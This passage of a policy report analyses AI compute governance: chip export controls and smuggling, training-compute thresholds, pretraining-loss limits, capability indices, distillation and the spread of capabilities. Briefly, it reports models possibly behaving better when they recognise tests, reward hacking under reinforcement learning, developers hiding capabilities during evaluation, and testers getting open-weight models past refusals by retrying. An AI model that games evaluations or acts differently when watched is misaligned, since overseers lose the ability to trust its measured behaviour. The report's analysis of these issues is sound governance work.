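Defenders reply that comparing each country's best model misses much of what compute provides. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones in 2025, but that the United States would keep a large advantage in total computing capacity. A country with more chips can run more copies of a model for more users and more tasks.

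Defenders also think the shortage has held back Chinese models. ChinaTalk cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that leading US laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that should give them a lead of about 13 months. The observed lead is seven months, and the institute attributes most of the difference to distillation, in which Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models. On this view, hardware still matters a great deal, but distillation partly substitutes for it. Better algorithms are a less convincing explanation, because American laboratories can use them too and have more chips to run them on.

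The controls may not be the main cause of the compute gap, even if the gap explains the lag. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI, so they might have bought far fewer chips than American companies even without the controls. If a 16-fold compute advantage, or four doublings, produces a 13-month lead, each doubling adds a little over three months. If American companies would have had a 12-fold advantage without the controls, the controls have added about a month to the lead. If the advantage would have been fourfold, they have added more than six months. Nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth, partly because the Chinese firms' low revenue may result from having too few chips to serve customers.

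China's choices make the comparison even harder. Nvidia and AMD argue that controls speed up the growth of a Chinese chip industry. If they are right, a short-term delay could have a long-term downside. IFP, the institute behind the 13-month estimate, replies that equipment controls keep Huawei from producing enough chips, and that Beijing would steer buyers towards Chinese suppliers whatever Washington allowed. China's refusal of the H20 fits that reply, but it also means that China caused some of the shortage since 2025.

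The evidence that export controls have had an effect is strongest for chip production, where engineers can trace particular weaknesses to machines and memory that China cannot freely buy. The controls have likely also reduced China's total compute by a sizeable amount. They have probably held back the quality of Chinese models too, by somewhere between a few weeks and most of a year.

### Enforcement and the pending bills

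Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell those to data centres and cloud companies. After a server has been resold several times, the original seller may not know where it is. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, one customer, the Singapore company Megaspeed, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. In a separate case, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

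In November 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. He blamed a complicated supply chain and denied that Nvidia had broken the law. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after Megaspeed blocked some inspections, but that Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The Justice Department is still investigating.

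The government was also slow. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Lau and colleagues report that the handover followed a call or message from Nvidia's lawyers. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. It added Megaspeed to the Entity List in November 2026.

Congress is close to passing three bills that would tighten the controls:

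- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and limit remote access to advanced chips abroad.
- The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. If negotiations failed, the United States would apply its own rules to foreign companies.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location of advanced AI chips sent abroad, or to monitor the inventory.

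None is law yet. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on December 3 to include all three in the annual defence bill. Both chambers still have to pass that bill, which they have done every year for half a century. BIS already presumes denial for Blackwell chips, so the AI Overwatch Act would mainly stop a president from reversing that policy as easily as Trump reversed the one on the H200.

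Location verification would address the problem Huang described. In one proposed method, a trusted server sends a message to a chip, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. This is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but in late November 2026 the company announced that many cloud customers outside the United States must install software that can report the location of Nvidia's processors.

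Such a system would alert officials soon after a chip moved or stopped responding, instead of months later. It would not bring the chip back, and it would do little about the hundreds of thousands already in China. It also can't identify who is using a chip, so the limits on remote access would still depend on data centres checking their customers.

### Slowing a rival and limiting everyone

A country that wants to stay ahead of a rival can tolerate a lot of leakage. Even if smuggling increased the compute China bought or made legally by half, the United States would keep a large lead. A worldwide limit on training could tolerate much less. The 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's central estimate could carry out about 20 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, each in 90 days. If governments agreed to ban runs of that size, this much untracked hardware could defeat the ban.

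The politics would differ too. Both American parties support the chip bills, which cost Nvidia some sales but don't restrict domestic AI developers and may even help them. A limit on all developers would burden the country's most valuable companies and their customers. The chip controls have a popular goal and a foreign target, yet the government changed its policy several times in two years and offered access to restricted chips in return for a share of the revenue. This suggests it would struggle to keep a limit on all developers steady for the decade required.

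A worldwide limit might be easier to enforce than export controls in one respect, though. China has no reason to help the United States keep chips out of China, and its resale market is legal. If China had agreed to a limit because it also feared the technology, it could close that market and let inspectors count its chips. Four years of export controls provide no evidence on whether it would, because the United States has used them to get ahead of China and has never offered to limit itself in return.

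## Training-compute thresholds and the measures proposed in their place

Export controls restrict who can buy chips, while compute thresholds attach legal duties to large training runs. So far those duties are mostly to report on, test and protect the model, which makes a threshold a mild form of direct control. But a legislature could use the same threshold to require a licence or impose a ban.

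### From an estimate to a legal duty

Developers can estimate training compute before they start, because they choose in advance both the number of weights, N, and the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, D. The rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each token then gives:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight for each token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 400 billion weights (4 × 10^11) and 15 trillion training tokens (1.5 × 10^13) therefore takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 and California's is 10^26, so this model would trigger the EU's duties but not California's.

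The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, though the developer can contest this. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the hardware it runs on. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that a model below the threshold can fall under the same rules, because the Act also allows classification by technical indicators and benchmarks.

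Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Their developers must publish a report on each new model when they deploy it and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, according to thezvi's *AI #148*. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order, which had also used the 10^26 threshold.

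Both the EU and California count compute used after pretraining as well as during it. Suppose the model in the example generates two trillion tokens of attempted solutions during reinforcement learning, using two operations per weight for each token, and then trains on half of them, using six. That adds 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 11%. Heim and Koessler preferred to count only pretraining. In 2024 the later stages usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and outside developers often repeated them on models they had downloaded, so counting them would have meant a lot of paperwork for little gain. That reasoning has weakened as developers have come to rely more on reinforcement learning.

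The approximation also leaves room for dispute. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their weights for each token. Such a model might have two trillion weights, use 200 billion at a time, and train on 15 trillion tokens. Counting only the weights in use gives 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below California's threshold, while counting all of them gives 1.8 × 10^26, which is above it. The smaller figure is closer to the work the chips do. But Sara Hooker (2024) found in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that none of the rules then in force specified how to treat such models.

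### A first filter and what it misses

Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as an easy way to pick out the few models that deserve a close look. A developer knows roughly how much compute a run will take before it begins, so it can put security in place before there are weights to steal. It also can't easily cheat, since using less compute with the same methods produces a worse model. A cloud company can check the figure without seeing the developer's code or data. The burden falls on organisations that can afford it, because even at an optimistic rental price a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in 2024.

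Heim and Koessler treat compute as only a rough indicator of risk. More compute tends to reduce prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean greater capability, and greater capability tends to mean more risk, but each of these correlations is imperfect. If each were 0.8 and nothing else connected the quantities, compute and risk would correlate at only about 0.5. Heim and Koessler therefore want a threshold to trigger notification, testing and a few precautions, and want the test results to determine which safeguards a developer must keep. Other laws work this way, such as the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU without assuming that every large platform is harmful.

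Hooker, who then headed a research lab at the AI developer Cohere, called the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her main evidence was that small models were overtaking much larger ones. Among models with up to 13 billion weights, the best score on a public leaderboard rose from 39% to 77% in about two years. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion weights, easily beat Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

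This comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because thresholds count compute rather than weights. Llama 3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion, so by the formula above they took about 7 × 10^23 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Falcon had 22 times as many weights but used only about five times as much compute. A threshold between the two would still have covered Falcon but not Llama, the better model.

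Hooker also argued that nobody had justified the choice of 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number, and that training compute leaves out much of what makes a system capable. Techniques applied after pretraining can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Training compute also doesn't distinguish a model with safety training from one without. Developers could also exploit special categories, for example by keeping biological data below half of the training data to avoid the 2023 executive order's lower threshold for biological models.

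Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. Their reply is effective against some of her objections. If a threshold catches a model that turns out to be harmless, because of its safety training or for any other reason, the evaluation can clear it, and only the effort of testing is wasted. The reply is weaker against the objection about small models, because a dangerous model below the threshold never gets that evaluation.

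Developers can produce such models in several ways. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation, fine-tuning and extra compute at inference among the methods that make thresholds less effective. Suppose the 400-billion-weight model above generates a trillion tokens of training text for a model with 30 billion weights, which trains on 20 trillion tokens in all. Generating the text takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP and training takes 3.6 × 10^24, so the total is less than half the EU threshold. The smaller model still inherits some of the abilities of the larger one, which is well above the threshold.

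Inference compute is harder to fit into a threshold. Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, points out that a model below the threshold may match one above it if its user pays for enough computation on each answer. A threshold that counted inference compute would depend on how people use the model as well as on how the developer built it. However, Ord doubts that a model at GPT-4's level could make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute.

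A fixed threshold can also catch too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that by the end of 2028 there would be 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26. Hooker proposed a threshold that moves automatically, set at some percentile of the models released each year. That would keep the regulator's workload steady. But a developer could not be sure before training whether its model would be above the threshold, and the rule would catch the same share of models each year, however many were dangerous. Heim and Koessler accept that regulators should update thresholds but note that the right direction is unclear. More efficient training is a reason to lower them, while cheaper computing, which brings small companies within their scope, is a reason to raise them.

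### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published in Transformer when GPT-4 was the leading model, defended thresholds on the ground that the best language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic published information that doesn't fit this pattern. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them considerably less, and that some of the models below 10^26 had advanced the frontier.

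In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reports that the figures include reinforcement learning, so these models are below the line even on the broad count that California uses. "Most" still allows for exceptions, and another contributor to the thread thinks that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10^26.

McCandlish concluded that a 10^26 threshold on its own would miss some capable models, and said that because of reliance on it, the rules had already failed to cover the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic supported SB 53 with 10^26 as a starting point, but since June 2026 has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

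Until the disclosure, outsiders had to guess. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculative estimate of about 10^27 FLOP for Mythos Preview, based on Anthropic's overall supply of compute. McCandlish says outsiders have generally overestimated how much compute Claude models need. Developers usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons, so a regulator needs records from the developer or its cloud provider to know whether a model exceeds a threshold.

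Lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP would solve the immediate problem, but perhaps not for long. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it falls tenfold in just over two years, and the 10^25 threshold will then miss models as capable as those the 10^26 threshold misses today. Developers also differ in efficiency. If one needs 3 × 10^25 FLOP for a model and another needs 2 × 10^26 for an equally good one, a threshold low enough to cover both will also cover much weaker models from the second developer. Compute is a fairly good guide to the relative capability of one developer's models from the same period, but a worse one across companies or years.

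Compute still matters as an input. The compute total for a finished model leaves out failed runs and the experiments that produced its training methods. A developer with better methods can still do more with more chips. McCandlish himself said that compute remains an important foundation of AI research. The disclosure therefore weakens the case for using one run's compute to measure a model's capability much more than it weakens the case for tracking or limiting how many chips a developer has.

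It also matters whether a government is applying a domestic law or verifying compliance with a treaty. A domestic law can require known companies to declare their training runs, and a lower threshold makes that only slightly harder. Treaty verifiers have to detect undeclared runs, and an ordinary data centre could hide a 10^25 FLOP run. For this reason, backslashN calls the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute. A reply in the same thread argues that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities take. Its author guesses that even with the latest methods, a model as capable as the first Claude Fable 5 would still need about 10^26 FLOP.

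### Limits on pretraining loss

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, proposes a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens. With the usual natural logarithm, a loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct token a typical probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%. Perplexity is another way to express the same quantity.

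Pachocki reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, measured on OpenAI's own code. At about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to produce major results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a loss they will not go below until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

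Loss has a clear advantage over compute as a threshold measure. If a better method lets a developer train an equally good model with a tenth of the compute, the loss stays the same, so the model remains on the same side of a loss threshold. A developer can also measure loss throughout pretraining, stop when it reaches the limit, and forecast it fairly well. An employee of the evaluation group METR, writing in a personal capacity, called it "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason, according to thezvi.

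Pachocki acknowledges that loss leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, treats this as a serious flaw. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. IT之家 gives the figures:

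| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher, mainly because of reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller effect of the same kind, with nearly identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's figures also support Kaplan, since thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss although they are almost three years apart.

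Pachocki could reply that better pretraining helps make later gains possible. GPT-4's pretraining made it good enough at step-by-step reasoning for reinforcement learning to build on that skill, so a low enough limit might cap what later training can achieve. But the figures for o3 show that a developer can make a great deal of progress before reaching such a cap. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training alone to turn them into superhuman AI researchers.

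Kaplan also worries that a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase high scores or pursue the wrong goals. He points to Anthropic's automated misalignment scores (lower is better), which fall from 3.19 for its small Haiku 5.5 model to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is only weak evidence that more pretraining makes models safer. Kaplan acknowledges that newer models are better at recognising tests, and they may behave better when they do.

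A developer could also game the loss limit by making its model look less capable than it is, the opposite of what companies want on most benchmarks. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which could be extremely capable but would have infinite measured loss because it gives zero probability to some tokens that do occur. An auditor would spot that trick, but subtler versions might be hard to tell from legitimate design choices. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit because they expect auditors to catch the worst abuses and companies to improve the standard over time.

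Comparing companies is an easier problem to solve. Each developer has its own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, and longer tokens are harder to predict. Suppose one tokenizer divides a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens and another into 200. A model with a loss of 0.8 per token using the first predicts the passage as well as a model with a loss of 1.0 per token using the second, because both losses add up to 200. Dividing that total by the number of bytes puts the two models on the same scale. The developers would also need to use the same test text. OpenAI and Anthropic currently measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Microsoft has shown that a shared test is possible by running one of its models on OpenAI's test data with the same tokenizer, reporting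 a loss of 0.819.

### Capability indices

Kaplan would rather measure what models can do after all their training. The Epoch Capabilities Index places models and tests on a single scale using item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare pupils who took different papers. In its usual form, the method predicts a model's score on a test as:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

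Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a describes how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score is 50% if capability equals difficulty, and 88% if a(C − D) is 2. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a program estimates C, D and a together from all the available results, so a model can get a score even if nobody has run every test on it.

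This index would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5, and it captures the effect of better training methods and of reinforcement learning. But the developer learns the final score only after training, so a rule that relies on it may take effect too late. Testing partly trained versions would give some warning, though perhaps not of a sudden jump late in training.

The scores are also too imprecise for a sharp legal threshold. Epoch AI gives o3 a public score of 147.1, with a 90% range from 145.3 to 148.5. If the threshold were 146, nobody could be confident that o3 was above it. The scores also depend on which tests are used. Anthropic used 25 evaluations to score some earlier models but only 11 for Claude Opus 4.8, and the scores of older models shifted slightly, as *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* reports. A regulator would have to control the set of tests and replace them as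 models reached the top marks, or developers could choose tests that kept their models below the threshold.

A general index can also miss the ability a regulator cares about most. A model built for biology might score poorly overall because it can't write software, yet be very useful for designing a pathogen. A developer that wants to avoid duties also has a reason not to draw out its model's full abilities during testing. Kaplan therefore suggests combining an index with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, records of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors who work inside the company.

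### Duties that attach to the developer

Lawmakers can avoid much of the difficulty of measuring models by regulating the companies that build them. A law might cover any company whose revenue, research spending or total computing power exceeds a set amount. Regulators can get these figures from accounts and contracts before a training run begins. The law can also apply to a company's experiments and internal deployment.

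SB 53 already does this in part, since its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to thezvi, the licensing scheme in the proposed FRONTIER Act would also apply only to companies with very large revenue and AI spending. Anthropic's recommended threshold of 10^25 FLOP likewise covers only large developers, so universities and small businesses could train models above it without new duties.

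Size can mislead too, and revenue is probably the worst measure of it. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product has no revenue. A company that gives its open-weight models away may earn little from them, even though it has less control over their use than a company that sells access. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $39 million at the rental price used earlier, $5.60 an hour for each chip, and companies that earn far less than $500 million a year can easily afford that. Research spending or total compute would be better measures, but companies could still divide the work among affiliates unless the law added their totals together.

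Regulating by company can also cover too many models. A large company may build hundreds, most of them for tasks such as sorting photographs or predicting sales, and a law that required full evaluations of them all would waste effort on harmless software. After deciding which companies to watch, a regulator still has to choose which of their models to examine. Compute is better suited to that task, because the models being compared come from the same developer and period, as long as the regulator can add a smaller model when its test results are worrying.

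## How capabilities spread, and how fast

Critics of direct control argue that it can't work for long, because other developers soon reproduce whatever a frontier model can do, and with less compute. If they are right, a limit on chips or training only delays the spread of capabilities, and its value depends on how long the delay lasts. Better methods and cheaper chips lower the cost of training an equally capable model, while theft and open-weight release let people get a capable model without training one.

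### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Suppose a capability takes C0 FLOP of training compute when it first appears, and algorithmic progress divides the compute it needs by g every year. After t years it needs:

C(t) = C0 / g^t

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that g, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year, is about 6. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. A 90-day training run that needs 32,000 chips today would then need about 900.

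Measuring g is difficult because frontier developers improve their methods and add compute at the same time. Ho and colleagues therefore began with three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models within a generation share a training recipe, so differences in their scores show the effect of compute alone. On average, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) raised a model's score by 0.168 on their capability scale. Ho and colleagues then subtracted the effect of compute from the scores of frontier models and found that the remainder rose by about 0.297 a year. To get that yearly gain from compute alone, a developer would need about six times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)).

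The estimate is very uncertain. It relies on only 12 Llama models, and the generations disagree. Llama 2 implies a fourfold yearly fall and Llama 3.1 a 20-fold one, and the full range runs from no fall at all to 50-fold. The consequences for a government trying to limit training runs differ enormously:

| Yearly fall (g) | Compute needed after two years | Chips for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no fall) | 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 |
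| 3 | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 3,600 |
| 6 | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 900 |
| 20 | 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 80 |
| 50 | 4 × 10^22 FLOP | 13 |

Progress in image recognition was slower. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites research in which the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, a 2.5-fold fall each year. Anthropic's disclosure that it advanced the frontier with runs below 10^26 FLOP suggests that language models are improving faster than that. But a method that one company keeps secret does not reduce the compute others need until it leaks or another company rediscovers it. Capabilities may therefore spread more slowly than efficiency gains at the frontier would suggest.

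Cheaper hardware adds to the effect. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys in machine learning chips doubled about every two years. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $390 million at the rental price used earlier. After two years of algorithmic progress at sixfold a year, the same capability would cost about $11 million, or about $5.4 million if computing also became half as expensive. Many companies and almost any government could afford that. In an earlier case, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or nearly fourfold a year. Hardware gains help only developers who can get the newer chips, so export controls slow the spread of these gains more than they slow the spread of algorithms.

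The prices users pay for answers from a finished AI model have fallen faster than training costs. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at five- to tenfold, and cites estimates for two sets of mathematics problems that range from about threefold to more than 24-fold. These prices reflect cheaper inference and competition between sellers as well as better training, so putting 13 into the formula above would probably understate how much compute a new developer needs. They are more relevant to misuse, because they affect how many attempts a criminal can afford.

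### Following the leader

A developer that starts late can save on research as well as compute. ChinaTalk compares Chinese laboratories to cyclists who ride close behind a leader to avoid the wind. The laboratories can read about promising techniques on American researchers' blogs, and they hear other ideas informally. They can also wait to buy specialised datasets and practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Leading laboratories pay a premium for new ones, which suppliers often sell more widely and far more cheaply some months later. Chip controls do little to stop laboratories from picking up ideas or buying training materials in these ways.

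Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is the most contested way to follow leading AI developers. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 8, 2026), the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They thought the Chinese government probably knew. According to the agencies, the companies get around restrictions on Chinese users through resellers called "transfer stations" and save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers.

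American companies had already made similar accusations. According to Just Security, Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fake accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. ChinaTalk reports that about 13 million of these came from a MiniMax campaign focused on programming by AI agents, and describes a later Alibaba campaign with 151 million exchanges.

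China's Commerce Ministry replied the day after the advisory. It called the accusations groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* adds that the ministry objected to security agencies intervening in ordinary business on behalf of private companies. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to the country's own technological strength.

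The two governments were partly arguing about different things. The US agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique and object to companies evading access rules, so defending the technique does not answer their objection. But the agencies also claimed that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, and a count of exchanges doesn't show how much those exchanges improved the models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) similarly concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. It also found that American firms help to supply the data.

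Distillation does not remove the need for compute. Ten billion tokens would be less than a tenth of a percent of the 15 trillion in the pretraining example used earlier, so a company that distils still has to pretrain a model or download one. Distillation mainly saves the cost of producing good examples of reasoning and programming, which can make a model look cheaper to develop than it was. The US agencies dispute DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained by distillation, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

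American developers have begun to restrict distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and run programs that flag attempts to extract it. ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's early estimate that these measures cut data harvesting by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios argued in April that distilled abilities might not hold up as such defences improve.

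The defences have gaps, though. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved dramatically when trained on the reconstructions. Programming skill is especially hard to protect, because customers have to be able to see the instructions a model runs on their computers, and a distiller can test which code works. This matters for safety because programming skill is useful for both cyberattacks and AI research.

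According to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent concluded that Chinese companies "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models. This is plausible for a company that only copies, but one that also does its own reinforcement learning could in principle overtake the model it started from.

### Stolen weights and published weights

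A thief who copies a model's weights gets its capabilities without having to train it. The 200-gigabyte file described earlier would take less than half an hour to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and a model 20 times as large would take about nine hours. The thief then needs only enough chips to run the model.

Stolen weights lose value as newer models appear, since the thief gets neither the next model nor the methods for training it. In some cases stolen methods may be worth more, because they make every later model cheaper. In 2024, according to Axios, US prosecutors indicted a former Google engineer for stealing technical AI trade secrets, rather than a finished model, and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

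Releasing a model's weights openly has a wider effect than most thefts would, because anyone can download them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the safeguards built into recent open-weight models hardly hindered the institute's testers. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after a few repeated attempts.

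These models are also cheap to run. AISI estimates that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Some models do not need a data centre. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several popular tests. The House Homeland Security Committee found Chinese open-weight models in wide use across the American economy, often in ways that are hard to track.

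Whether open-weight models keep spreading frontier capabilities depends on what their developers publish. A company that publishes today's best model can keep the next one private. Alibaba offers its newest large model, Qwen 4, only through its own service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. But a single capable developer can supply everyone else if it keeps publishing.

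### Training spread over many sites

A developer without a large data centre could combine many smaller ones. The main obstacle is the time it takes to send data between them. During ordinary training, the chips pool their adjustments to the weights after every step. For a model with 400 billion weights, at two bytes per adjustment, each set is 800 gigabytes and takes about 64 seconds to send over a connection of 100 gigabits per second. If a training step takes ten seconds, chips at separate sites would spend most of their time waiting.

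Developers can reduce the waiting by letting each site train alone for many steps before the sites combine their results. With one exchange every 100 steps, the chips in this example would wait only about 6% of the time. But the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the developer usually gets a somewhat worse model from the same compute. A large company with its own fast links between sites can exchange results more often, so its model loses less quality.

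In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens. The machines were on three continents, and their chips were computing 83% to 96% of the time. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, the run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1,700 times less than 10^26. If g is 6, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would be within reach of a run that size in just over four years, or sooner if dispersed runs grow, as they probably will. For now, dispersed training is a bigger problem for controls on older capabilities than for controls on new ones.

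### How far behind the followers are

The combined effect of these channels shows up in how long other developers take to match the frontier. Estimates come from Epoch AI, from AISI and from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), among others:

| Models compared | Estimated lag |
|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones since 2023 (Epoch AI) | seven months on average, between four and 14 |
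| Open-weight models behind closed ones, early 2026 (Epoch AI) | four months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind the frontier, April 2026 (CAISI) | about eight months |
| GLM-5.2 on short hacking tasks, June 2026 (AISI) | four months |
| GLM-5.2 on simulated network attacks, June 2026 (AISI) | just under seven months |
| Chinese models behind American ones, December 2026 (ChinaTalk) | six to seven months |

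All of these estimates convert test scores into time. CAISI, for example, used results from 16 benchmarks to place 35 models on one scale, with a method similar to that of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the time a task that the DeepSeek model solves half the time. CAISI then looked for an earlier American model at DeepSeek V4 Pro's level and found GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

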